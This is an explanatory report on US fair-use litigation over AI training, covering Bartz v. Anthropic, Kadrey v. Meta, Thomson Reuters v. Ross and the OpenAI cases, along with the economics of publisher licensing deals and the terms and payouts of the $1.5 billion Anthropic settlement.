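The Copyright Act requires judges to consider four factors when deciding whether a use is fair: why and how the copier used the work, what kind of work it is, how much of it the copier took, and how the use is likely to affect the work's potential market (Maynard, Reichman and colleagues, 2025). Judges weigh the four together, without a formula. Whoever copied the work has to prove that the use was fair.

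Suppose the plumber sued a developer for training a chatbot on the forum answer about the radiator valve. On the first factor, a judge would ask whether the copying was commercial and whether it was "transformative", that is, served a new purpose. The developer would say it copied the answer to teach a model how language works. The plumber would reply that the chatbot now tells people how to free radiator valves, the same purpose the answer served. Both descriptions are accurate, and much of the litigation is about which one a judge should use.

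The second factor would favour the developer, because the law protects practical writing less strongly than fiction. On the third factor, the developer copied the whole answer, but judges have allowed complete copying when a new purpose required it. In 2015, the federal appeals court in New York let Google scan entire library collections, because a search index of books needs every word.

On the fourth factor, the judge would look for income that the plumber had lost or might lose. Nobody pays for a single forum answer, so the plumber could show very little lost income. The forum may have lost visitors and advertising, but it doesn't own the copyright in the answer.

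A forum user must register the copyright in a post before suing. American law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work, but normally only for owners who registered before the infringement began. Hardly any forum users register their posts. The main cases have therefore come from novelists, newspapers and other professionals, whose works are also easier to value than a forum post.

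### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors, including the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in San Francisco over the books it had used to train Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. It later spent millions of dollars on printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept both sets of files in a central library and drew on them for training.

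William Alsup, the judge who had dismissed X's suit against Bright Data, ruled in June 2025 by summary judgment, which decides points without a trial when the facts aren't in real dispute. He treated each kind of copying as a separate use. He found the training fair, calling it "exceedingly transformative". He also found the scanning fair, because Anthropic had replaced each paper copy it owned with a digital one and hadn't passed the files to anyone else.

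Alsup ruled that a later fair use didn't excuse Anthropic for pirating a library of books it could have bought. He sent the piracy claim to trial, and Anthropic settled it for $1.5 billion.

The authors also argued that Claude would help people write competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to competing books. He also didn't count lost licence fees as harm, because in his view the Copyright Act doesn't entitle authors to a market for training licences. The authors hadn't alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, so he didn't have to rule on that.

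Copying most web pages falls somewhere between buying a book and pirating one. Copying a public page that a server sends to any visitor looks more like buying, while taking an article from behind a paywall looks more like piracy. Alsup did not rule on either situation, but his reasoning gives publishers another reason to put barriers on their servers. If a developer bypasses a barrier, that may support a circumvention claim and weaken the developer's argument that it got the text lawfully.

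### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

Two days later, Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same federal district, ruled on a suit against Meta by thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman. Meta had trained its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Chhabria agreed that the training was highly transformative and gave Meta summary judgment. But he stressed that the authors had lost because they made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence. He expected training without permission to be illegal in many circumstances.

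Chhabria considered several ways Meta's copying might have hurt the market for the authors' books. If Llama repeated long passages, people might read them instead of buying the book, but tests couldn't get it to produce more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' works. The authors had also lost possible licence fees, but Chhabria rejected that loss as circular.

He thought a third theory, market dilution, could win. When a company trains a model on romance novels, among other books, the model's users can produce new romance novels in minutes. If thousands of these novels reach online shops, readers have more to choose from and buy fewer books by human authors, even if none of the new novels copies a sentence from an old one.

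The main objection to the dilution theory is that copyright doesn't protect authors from competition. Anyone may read a hundred romances, learn what makes them work and write another. Courts have usually asked whether the copy, or something containing the author's own expression, replaces the original. Under the dilution theory, a developer could be liable because of outputs that are themselves legal.

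Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because, he said, no earlier use of copyrighted books had come close to letting one person generate countless competing works with so little time and effort. He gives the better account of what language models can do, but it doesn't settle whether Congress meant the fourth factor to cover lawful competition.

Dilution is also hard to prove. An author whose sales fell from 10,000 copies to 8,000 after chatbots appeared would need evidence that readers had bought machine-written books instead, rather than fewer books altogether. The author might compare genres that had many AI-written books with genres that had few. The author would then have to show that copying protected books had caused the lost sales, because a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright text might also write romances that sell. The Kadrey plaintiffs had barely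 raised the theory, and Meta's expert found no effect on their sales.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, issued the first appellate ruling on AI training. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the legal points in a court's opinion. The start-up Ross Intelligence wanted to build a rival that could answer plain-language questions. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) notes that Ross closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit.

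The court's opinion, by Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, explains how the copying worked:

1. Ross hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos.
2. The contractor's writers turned Westlaw headnotes into legal questions.
3. Under each question, they put four to six passages from court opinions and labelled them great, good, topical or irrelevant. The "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
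4. Ross trained its software on the memos to recognise which passages answer which questions.

Ross's product returned passages from about ten million court opinions, which nobody holds copyright in. It never showed customers the headnotes, and it generated no text of its own. The trial judge compared the headnotes with the memo questions and the original opinions, and found it beyond reasonable dispute that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes.

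Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were creative enough to be protected by copyright and that Ross's use was unfair, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Ross had advertised itself against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

Baker Botts' *Third Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Ross v. Reuters* (2026) reports that Judge Emil Bove described the choice at the June hearing as one between a "cheat sheet" and a materially different technology. Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026) reports that the court later found the use "minimally transformative, at best". Westlaw used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, and the training step made little difference because Ross used them to build a product that did the same.

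Ross relied on the Google Books ruling and on cases that allow programmers to copy code so that different software can work together. The court distinguished both because Google's index didn't replace the books and the programmers had needed to copy the code. Ross could have written its questions from the free court opinions, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying".

On the third factor, Ross pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That is about 22,000, far more than the 2,243 in the ruling. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the trial judge had counted this factor in Ross's favour because the headnotes never reached the public. By Brinsa's account, the appeals court counted it against Ross because the company had taken more than it needed and copied each headnote whole.

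| Factor | Bartz (training only) | Kadrey | Ross, on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | For Anthropic | For Meta | For Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | For the authors | For the authors | Slightly for Ross |
| Amount used | For Anthropic | For Meta | For Thomson Reuters |
| Effect on the market | For Anthropic | For Meta, on the evidence presented | For Thomson Reuters |

In all three cases, the second factor favoured the losing side but did not change the outcome. The other three factors favoured the winner. They agreed because the judge's finding on purpose, under the first factor, affects the third and fourth. If the purpose is new, copying the whole work looks necessary and lost licence fees don't count. If the purpose is the same as the original's, the copy is likely to be a substitute.

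### What the Ross ruling covers

According to Baker Botts, Thomson Reuters claimed several kinds of market harm, including direct competition with Westlaw and damage to both its exclusive use of its own content for training AI and a potential market for licensing training data. The last matters most to people who write for the web, since few of them face a competitor as direct as Ross.

In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, the trial judge revised his own 2023 decision and found that Ross had harmed both Westlaw and a potential market for training data (Bibas (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion*). He wrote that it didn't matter whether Thomson Reuters had ever used the headnotes for training, since "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough". The law professor Matthew Sag criticised him for treating market effect as the most important fair use factor, though Sag thought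 the finding on that factor might be reasonable on the facts (Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*).

Montgomery-Reeves's statement of the Third Circuit's holding rests on direct competition and similar purpose, and doesn't mention licensing. Brinsa likewise reports that the fourth factor favored Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. Some accounts of the appeal suggest instead that the court turned Bibas's sentence into a general rule. Mills (2026), for example, reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the court ruled that training isn't fair use when a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging. An appeals court can uphold an order without adopting every reason the trial judge gave, so a publisher shouldn't cite this decision as having established a right to training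 fees.

Interested groups read the ruling in opposite ways. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, sees a warning to chatbot makers and titled its article *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). The Authors Alliance, a non-profit for authors who want their work widely read, thinks the decision does fair use a disservice. In its article *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen also objects that the court got "merger" wrong. Under this doctrine, copyright doesn't protect a phrase if there are only a few ways to express the idea behind it. There may be few ways to state a legal rule briefly and accurately.

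The Copyright Alliance has a good point about purpose. If training doesn't count as a purpose of its own, judges will ask what the finished product is for, and a chatbot that summarises the morning's news serves much the same purpose as a newspaper. But a general chatbot also writes code and translates letters, which newspapers don't do. Its developer can also argue that it needed enormous quantities of expressive writing and had no free equivalent, whereas Ross had ten million court opinions. The ruling should therefore worry companies that train a specialised product on a competitor's content more than companies that train general models.

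The decision binds only federal trial courts in the Third Circuit, and the main chatbot cases are in New York and California. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this wasn't a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expected others to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

### The OpenAI litigation

The largest pending test of fair use is before Sidney Stein, the Manhattan judge who compared robots.txt to a sign on a lawn. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. A dozen similar cases were combined in April 2025, and in September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The plaintiffs object to the training, OpenAI's use of pirated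 books and some of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says its training is fair use and its answers don't infringe.

The publishers assert 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, and the news companies want damages for each article. At the usual minimum of $750, that many works would come to:

10,800,000 × $750 = $8.1 billion

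The real figure could be much lower, because some works may not qualify and Stein could treat all the articles in one issue as a single work. It could also be much higher, since the maximum for deliberate infringement is 200 times the minimum. Even a modest chance of losing gives OpenAI a strong reason to settle.

On 4 September, the US Justice Department sided with OpenAI and filed a statement urging Stein to find that training on copyrighted works is fair use. This differs from the US Copyright Office's report of May 2025, which concluded that some training would be fair and some wouldn't, and that the fourth factor would count against unlicensed use where licences were available. Neither document binds a judge. Ross drew the Third Circuit's attention to the Justice Department's statement but lost. Thomson Reuters had replied that the statement didn't support Ross's defence (Law360's *Thomson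 Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*).

Stein also approved 56 amicus briefs, written arguments from people and organisations outside the case. Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, counted 52 that had arrived by the 30 October deadline, of which 26 supported the plaintiffs, 18 supported the defendants and 8 were neutral. OpenAI published excerpts from 20 that backed fair use and accused the *Times* of seeking "an undeserved payday". One excerpt came from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, which argued that developers analyse works in training and don't copy them for anyone to read. The Association of American Publishers and its allies answered that fair use shouldn't replace payment where licensing is practical.

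The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. It told Stein that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably wasn't. The distinction fits the four factors well. If ChatGPT fetches the plumber's answer and repeats most of it to someone with a stuck valve, it serves the same purpose as the plumber's answer, and the text reaches a reader who then has no reason to visit the forum. Training on the same answer has a diffuse effect on the model, which may never repeat it.

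If Stein accepts this distinction, publishers could lose their claim for old training copies and still be able to charge for other uses of their work. News companies would gain the most. Novelists would gain much less, because few people use a chatbot to retrieve a chapter of a novel.

Dilution is in dispute here too, and several of the briefs attack it. In October, Stein struck from the plaintiffs' evidence a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human ones, after OpenAI said that the study's author had failed to disclose a conflict of interest over funding. The author denies the conflict, but the plaintiffs didn't oppose the motion. They may have other evidence of displacement, and they need it, because the authors in Kadrey lost for lack of such evidence.

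The final briefs were due on 6 November, with oral argument to follow. When Hendrix wrote on 11 November, Stein had not yet taken up the question. Whoever loses will probably appeal his ruling to the Second Circuit, which covers New York.

### The circularity argument

The judges who have ruled so far disagree about whether a lost licence fee counts as market harm. Suppose a publisher sells licences to train on its articles for $1 million, and a developer copies the articles without one. The publisher has lost $1 million only if the law required the developer to buy a licence, and it did not if the copying was fair use. A judge who counts the fee as harm, and then relies on that harm to find the use unfair, has assumed that the publisher had a right to be paid, which is what the case is supposed to decide.

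On appeal, Ross argued that there was no separate market for headnotes, and that it would be circular to find harm in a training market that Thomson Reuters had itself created. Thomson Reuters replied that Ross's own conduct showed that somebody was willing to pay for this kind of data. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Ross had asked for a licence, been refused, and then paid a third party. Ross answered that it was the only company that had used headnotes for AI, and that a single buyer hardly amounted to a market.

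Ignoring licence fees altogether would also be circular, because whether a licensing market exists depends partly on how people expect courts to rule. If developers may copy without paying, few will buy licences, and a judge will then find no market to harm.

The Second Circuit has tried to avoid this circularity by asking what kind of market is at stake. In a 1994 case about scientists at the oil company Texaco who had photocopied journal articles, it held that lost licence fees count only in markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to be developed. Publishers already sold photocopying licences through a central agency, so Texaco's failure to pay counted against it. But in 2006, the court allowed a publisher to reprint small images of Grateful Dead concert posters in an illustrated history. It held that copyright owners can't claim a transformative use for themselves merely by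 offering licences for it.

Under these rulings, the first factor largely decides whether lost fees count. Alsup and Chhabria both found training transformative and so disregarded the fees. But in 2018 the Second Circuit ruled against TVEyes, a service that let clients search and watch television clips. The court found the service somewhat transformative but still counted the fees Fox News might have earned. Stein has to follow all three decisions, so he has precedents for either result.

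The growing number of licences strengthens the publishers' case. In 2023 a developer could plausibly say that nobody sold training rights, but the hundreds of content licences in place by 2026 make that claim harder to defend. In an amicus brief, the Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency, a talent agency, told Stein that training licences are workable.

A developer that signs a licence, however, may be paying for something other than training rights, such as paywalled articles, a convenient data feed, the right to quote in live answers, or an end to a lawsuit. It could want all of these while believing that it may train for free on whatever it already has. Only a separate price for training rights would be clear evidence of a market for them, and few published deals include one.

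### Reasons to sign and reasons to hold back

A training licence may cost a developer more than its price, because it can become evidence in other copyright cases. Suppose a company faces $2 billion in other copyright claims and has a 30% chance of losing them. A publisher offers it a licence for $20 million. If signing would raise the chance of losing to 31%, the expected cost of the other claims would rise by 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million, so the licence would effectively cost $40 million.

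In an internal message disclosed in the Kadrey case, a Meta employee warned that licensing even one book would undermine the company's fair use strategy. But each further licence adds less legal risk, because a company with fifty licences has already shown that it will pay. A developer that has never signed a licence can still have its competitors' deals used against it, because the fourth fair use factor concerns the market as a whole.

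Developers therefore have reason to buy copies instead of permission. After Bartz, a company can buy a printed book, scan it and train on it without creating any evidence of a market for training rights. For web content, it can pay for an API or a data feed and describe the payment as a fee for access. A publisher negotiating such a contract should want it to mention training explicitly and price it separately.

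Large developers may eventually prefer a licensing market. If courts required payment, a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on content would face less competition from start-ups that can't. Licensing new content wouldn't protect the company from claims over past copying, so its best outcome would be to keep using the content it already has without paying, while everyone else has to pay for access.

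Each licence a publisher signs helps all publishers prove that training rights have value. A newspaper can hold out for a better price and still cite its competitors' contracts in court, but if every publisher holds out, there will be no contracts to cite. Signing for a low price is also risky, because a developer can use that price to argue that the harm is small. A publisher that accepts $100,000 for its entire archive will struggle to persuade a jury that another developer owes it $10 million for the same articles.

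A licence that settles a lawsuit is safer for the developer than one signed beforehand. American rules of evidence restrict the use of settlements to prove that a disputed claim was valid or how much it was worth, so other publishers may be unable to rely on the deal. A developer that expects to pay a particular publisher eventually may do better to wait until that publisher sues.

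## What developers pay in publisher licences and the Anthropic settlement

OpenAI reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, more than $250 million over five years for the use of its journalism. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Only OpenAI's payment bought permission to use the material, although people cite both sums as evidence of what training data is worth. Anthropic has to destroy the pirated files and got no permission to use the books in future.

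### What a licence contains

A publisher can sell its archive, a live feed of new articles, or both. An archive suits training, while a feed suits a chatbot that answers questions about today's news. A feed gives the publisher more bargaining power when the contract is renewed, because the publisher can stop sending new articles but can't take old ones out of a trained model.

The contract also lists the permitted uses. A training licence lets the developer train a model on the text. A display licence lets it show users extracts or summaries, usually with a link to the publisher's site. Display is riskier for the publisher than training, because users may read the summary instead of visiting the site. *The New York Times* sold Amazon both rights in 2025, while it was suing OpenAI. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, that deal covers the newspaper's recipes and its sports site, *The Athletic*,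 and lets Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, use the content in summaries. HarperCollins sold Microsoft the right to train on some of its non-fiction books, with a limit on how much of their wording the model may repeat.

The fee can be fixed, depend on use, or combine the two. OpenAI pays Dotdash Meredith, a magazine publisher, at least $16 million a year plus a variable amount. The fixed part gives the publisher an income even if chatbot users ignore its articles, and the variable part adds to it when they use them. Like Cloudflare's payment by use, a variable fee can only reflect the display of articles.

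Developers may pay part of a licence fee in something other than money. News Corp receives part of its fee as credits for using OpenAI's models. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas warn that publishers who build these models into their own systems will find it harder to leave. Credits also inflate the published price. A million dollars' worth of credits costs OpenAI only what it spends on computing to honour them, and they are worth a million dollars to News Corp only if it would have bought that much anyway.

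Most licences are non-exclusive, so a publisher can license the same articles to several developers. A publisher that could license its archive to five developers for $10 million each should want more than $50 million to deal with only one. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list News Corp's contract as the only exclusive content licence among the deals they examined. They believe exclusivity raised its price, but the size of the increase can't be estimated from one contract.

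A developer that has already copied a publisher's old articles will also want a release, a promise not to sue over past copying. The release can be worth more than the content. If a publisher has a 10% chance of winning $200 million in court, its claim is worth roughly $20 million before legal costs, and the publisher should add that amount to the price of any licence that includes a release. Published figures rarely separate the price of the release from the price of the content, so part of a reported licence fee may be a settlement.

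The hardest term to write covers what happens when the contract ends. A developer can delete its copies of the articles and disconnect the feed, but it can't remove what a model has learned from them, so the contract has to state whether the developer may keep running models it trained during the term. Developers will resist having to retire those models, since training one can cost far more than the licence. If a developer may keep them, a five-year training licence is closer to a sale than a rental, because the developer can go on using what the models learned after the licence ends.

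The publisher still has something to sell at renewal, because developers replace their models often and will want the text for the next one. That advantage shrinks if the developer can train the new model on the old one's answers. A careful publisher would therefore ask for a clause that covers successor models as well as copies of the text.

### Pricing methods and known deals

Large publishers usually charge one fee for access to a whole archive or feed for a limited time. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this aggregate licensing, and contrast it with per-unit pricing, in which the buyer pays for each book, picture or minute of video. Unit prices vary enormously:

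| Unit | Price for AI training |
|---|---|
| Book | $5,000 |
| Minute of video | $1 to $4 |
| Music track | €0.30 to €2 |
| Stock image | 2 to 4 cents |

At these prices, one book costs the same as 125,000 to 250,000 images. Per-unit pricing works best when the units are easy to count and a publisher or agency can negotiate for many creators at once.

Developers also commission new material when the data they want doesn't exist. Mercor, which hires specialists to write training examples, had annual revenue of about $450 million by 2025, nine times what News Corp gets from OpenAI in an average year. That revenue comes from several AI companies and part of it goes to the specialists, but it suggests that developers will pay more for expert work made to order than for existing articles. Developers also pay firms such as Scale AI to label or clean data they already have.

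The following deals have at least partly public terms:

| Seller and buyer | Sum | Term, where known | What the buyer gets | Status of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | More than $250 million, partly in credits | Five years | News archive and other journalism | Reported |
| *The New York Times* and Amazon | $20–25 million a year | – | News, recipes and sport, for training and summaries | Reported |
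| Dotdash Meredith and OpenAI | At least $16 million a year, plus a variable fee | – | Magazine archives and online articles | Reported |
| Wiley and Anthropic, Amazon and Perplexity | $23 million | Limited | Scientific content, in a controlled environment | Confirmed |
| Taylor & Francis and Microsoft | About $10 million | – | Academic journals and textbooks, with restrictions | Reported |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | $5,000 a book | Three years | Training on non-fiction books whose authors agree | Reported |
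| Shutterstock and Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple | $25–30 million for each deal | Several years | Stock images, video and their descriptions | Reported |
| Freepik and unnamed AI companies | About $6 million | – | About 200 million images | Reported |

Wiley, an academic publisher, gave its figure in a filing to shareholders. The other sums come from news reports and trade organisations, and may include payments that depend on future use.

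HarperCollins's contract gives the clearest price for training alone. The publisher let each author decide, and those who agreed got half of the $5,000. The news contracts are harder to interpret because they cover both old and new articles, and both training and display.

Averaging these deals would also give a misleading market price. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's table contains 24 transactions between 2020 and 2025, including Meta's $14.3 billion purchase of 49% of Scale AI, which is an investment in a company rather than a data licence. The table leaves out most of the market because most data deals are private. The same archive is also worth different amounts to different buyers, since a developer that has already licensed three newspapers gains less from another than a developer that has licensed none.

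### Why most sites get no offer

If the home-repair forum's 50,000 pages average 300 words each, they contain 15 million words, about as many as 190 books of 80,000 words. At HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a book, the archive would be worth about $940,000, but no developer is likely to offer anything close to that.

The cost of negotiating is part of the reason. If lawyers and engineers cost a developer $50,000 per contract, that adds 0.02% to the cost of News Corp's content, but it is 25 times the $2,000 a year that the forum in the earlier example might earn from paid crawling. Signing 10,000 such forums would cost $500 million, not counting payments for their content. Developers therefore set a minimum deal size, and individual creators fall below it.

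A developer also can't tell whether text is useful without examining it, but once it has done so, it could have a copy. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox. A well-known newspaper can rely partly on its reputation, but the owner of an unfamiliar forum can't easily prove that it isn't full of spam or posts written by a chatbot.

The seller must also have the rights it claims to sell. A newspaper generally owns what its staff write, so it can promise the developer that nobody else will sue, but the forum's owner can promise this only if its users have granted a licence as broad as Reddit's.

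Finally, refusing a large publisher is legally riskier for developers. *The New York Times* can pay for years of litigation over articles whose copyright it has registered, a threat the forum can't match. A few publishers get offers because they combine valuable text with clear ownership and the means to sue.

### Terms of the Anthropic settlement

The Anthropic case was a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. Members who don't opt out in time share in any settlement but lose the right to sue separately over the claims it covers. In July 2025, a month after his fair use ruling, Judge William Alsup let the authors pursue the piracy claim as a class. The two sides reached a deal in August, and Alsup gave it preliminary approval in September. He has since retired, and his successor on the case, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20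 July 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, but the settlement covers only 482,460 works. To qualify, a book needed a standard commercial identifier, such as an ISBN, and a US copyright registration made within five years of publication. The registration also had to be made either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. Publishers Weekly notes that most of the works people first expected to qualify didn't.

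By April 2026, rightsholders had claimed 440,490 of the listed works, or 91.3%, an unusually high rate for a class action. Bartz v. Anthropic Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), filed in September, gives a final count of 449,731 works, or 93.2%.

In return for the money, class members gave up claims about Anthropic's copying of listed works up to 25 August 2025. The release covers what went into Anthropic's systems but not their output, so an author can still sue if Claude reproduces a chapter of a listed novel. The author can also sue if Anthropic pirates the novel again after that date.

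Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from the two libraries and every copy it made from them, unless it is legally required to preserve them as evidence. It doesn't have to destroy any model. Anthropic stated in the settlement that neither library was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) nevertheless describes the books as pirated copies that Anthropic used to train Claude. Anthropic's statement doesn't rule out their use in experiments or unreleased models, and the settlement didn't require the authors to agree with it.

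### What the settlement pays for each book

The settlement is often summarised as $3,000 a book. The exact figure depends on which works and which costs one counts:

| Calculation, before interest | Works | Amount per work |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fund, divided by all listed works | 482,460 | $3,109 |
| Fund after lawyers' fees, divided by works claimed by April | 440,490 | $3,175 |
| Fund after all costs, divided by works claimed by April | 440,490 | $3,127 |
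| Fund after all costs, divided by the final number of claims | 449,731 | $3,063 |

The amount per claimed work stays above $3,000 even after costs because the rest of the class divides the money for unclaimed works, and none of it goes back to Anthropic.

According to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), the lawyers first asked for $300 million in fees and then reduced the request to $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded $101.56 million, calculated as 3.75 times the value of their working hours, which was about $27.1 million. Authors Alliance puts the award at roughly $2,953 an hour. It left about $440 more for each claimed work than the original request would have. Martínez-Olguín also allowed $2.6 million for expenses, set aside $18.2 million for future costs, and cut the awards for the three authors who brought the case from $50,000 to $15,000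 each.

Anthropic is paying the settlement in four instalments. By August 2026 it had paid $1.05 billion plus interest, enough for a first distribution of $2,203.56 per work. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed this distribution for the week of 23 November, and *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that authors started receiving it that week. Two appeals by law firms that had been refused a share of the fees didn't delay the payments, because they don't challenge the settlement itself.

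The last $450 million was due by September 2027, or within 30 days of a qualifying fundraising event. Anthropic's stock market listing in November qualifies, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's blog post *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026) estimates that the second distribution will add about $930 per work.

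At trial, the authors could have asked for statutory damages of $750 to $150,000 a work. For the whole list, that comes to:

482,460 × $750 = about $362 million

482,460 × $150,000 = about $72.4 billion

The settlement is therefore a little over four times the ordinary minimum and about 2% of the maximum. The authors' lawyers and Martínez-Olguín stressed the first comparison, while many objectors relied on the second.

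### Why both sides settled

Anthropic faced a jury trial in December 2025 on a claim it was likely to lose at least in part, because Judge Alsup had already ruled that the pirated library wasn't fair use on the evidence before him. The lowest ordinary award would have totalled $362 million. Anthropic paid about $1.1 billion more than that to avoid a worse result, which was reasonable given the size of the possible verdicts. At $30,000 a work, the usual maximum when infringement isn't deliberate, the award would have totalled $14.5 billion. Even a 10% chance of that has an expected cost of $1.45 billion, nearly as much as the settlement.

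The settlement also ended the case with Alsup's ruling in Anthropic's favour, that training on books is fair use, still in place. The authors could have appealed that ruling after a trial. Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, cited the ruling when the settlement received final approval.

The authors had a strong claim, but going to trial was risky. In Bartz v. Anthropic Class Counsel's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), their lawyers explained that Anthropic had already asked the federal appeals court in California to undo the class. Without a class, most authors would have had to sue alone or drop their claims. A jury might have accepted Anthropic's fair use defence, or found that it had infringed innocently, which would have allowed damages as low as $200 a work. Even if the authors had won, an appeals court could have reconsidered fair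 use from scratch or cut a very large award, and they would have waited years for their money.

The lawyers had reason to emphasise these risks because they were seeking approval of a deal that would pay them, but the risks were real. At the preliminary hearing, Alsup pointed out that Anthropic could lawfully have bought a used book for a dollar and scanned it, so the damages might have been only "$1 or $5 or $10" a book. Those figures fit an author's actual loss better than statutory damages, which have a fixed minimum, but they show how a sceptical jury might have viewed the harm.

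### The price of piracy

Anthropic paid $3,000 per work because it had pirated the books, so the figure isn't the price of a training licence. If it had bought all 482,460 works for $10 each, it would have spent about $4.8 million on the books, plus the cost of scanning them. The settlement was about 310 times that purchase price. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could have trained on the purchased books without paying anyone for permission.

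How the settlement divides the money supports this reading. A specialist medical book and a forgotten thriller earn the same amount, although a developer buying training data would value them differently. Payment also depends on copyright registration, which affects what an author can win in court but not what a model can learn from the book. A book whose owner registered the copyright in time earns $3,000, while one whose owner never registered it earns nothing.

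The authors also gave up their claim over past training on the listed books, but Alsup had already rejected that claim, so its only remaining value was the chance of a successful appeal. They did not sell any future use. HarperCollins's $5,000 a book is a better guide to the price of training rights, though it covers only authors who were willing to accept it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas include the settlement in their table of data deals, where a reader could easily mistake it for an unusually large licence.

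The settlement may do little to raise licence prices. It makes piracy expensive, but a developer can avoid piracy by buying used books, which cost far less than licences. The settlement also adds little to a publisher's bargaining power over web pages that anyone can open for free, since developers don't need a pirate library to get them.

### The objections

The court received 54 objections and comments. The owners of only 1,802 works, fewer than 0.4% of those listed, opted out in time.

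Many objectors thought $1.5 billion was too little, both for the authors and as a punishment for a company of Anthropic's size. The settlement is less than 2% of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic later raised in its stock market listing. Martínez-Olguín answered that the objectors had compared the payment with the largest possible award and had left out the risk of losing. She also noted that other courts have questioned whether enormous statutory awards to a large class are constitutional. Her answer is convincing on the authors' compensation. It doesn't resolve the complaint about punishment, but a judge reviewing a settlement has to decide whether it is fair to the class, not whether it punishes the defendant enough.

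Other objectors wanted the settlement to cover more books, especially those that publishers had failed to register. Martínez-Olguín replied that registration provides evidence of ownership and makes statutory damages available, and that owners of unlisted books can still sue. But most of them would gain little by suing, because without statutory damages they would have to prove an actual loss from one pirated copy, and that would cost far more than they could recover.

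A related complaint concerned group registrations, which let an author register several books under one number. The settlement counts each number as one work. Courthouse News Service's *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026) reports that an author told the judge in May that this undercounted the eligible books. Martínez-Olguín replied, as with other missing books, that their owners haven't released any claims. That reply is weaker here because these authors did register their books and lost out because of how the lawyers built the list.

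Some objectors wanted Anthropic to delete its models, credit its sources, join a licensing scheme or stop training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín found that the case could not deliver these requests. Alsup had already held that scanning purchased books was fair use, so a trial over piracy was unlikely to end that practice.

Authors who wanted a trial could opt out of the settlement and sue for themselves. *Anthropic Settlement Update*, from Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals, mentions a group of lawsuits by 100 authors and publishers who did so. They include the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, who missed the opt-out deadline. Judge Martínez-Olguín excused her because she had learned of the case a day late, couldn't understand the English notice and then had a stroke. But the judge refused a late request from an entertainment lawyer to whom the administrator had sent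 three notices.

In *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), the Authors Guild welcomes the result and emphasises that authors keep their claims about Claude's outputs. Charles Graeber, one of the three authors who brought the case, told NPR that he was proud the authors had held together against Anthropic, but he hesitated to call the outcome a complete win (*Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, 2026).

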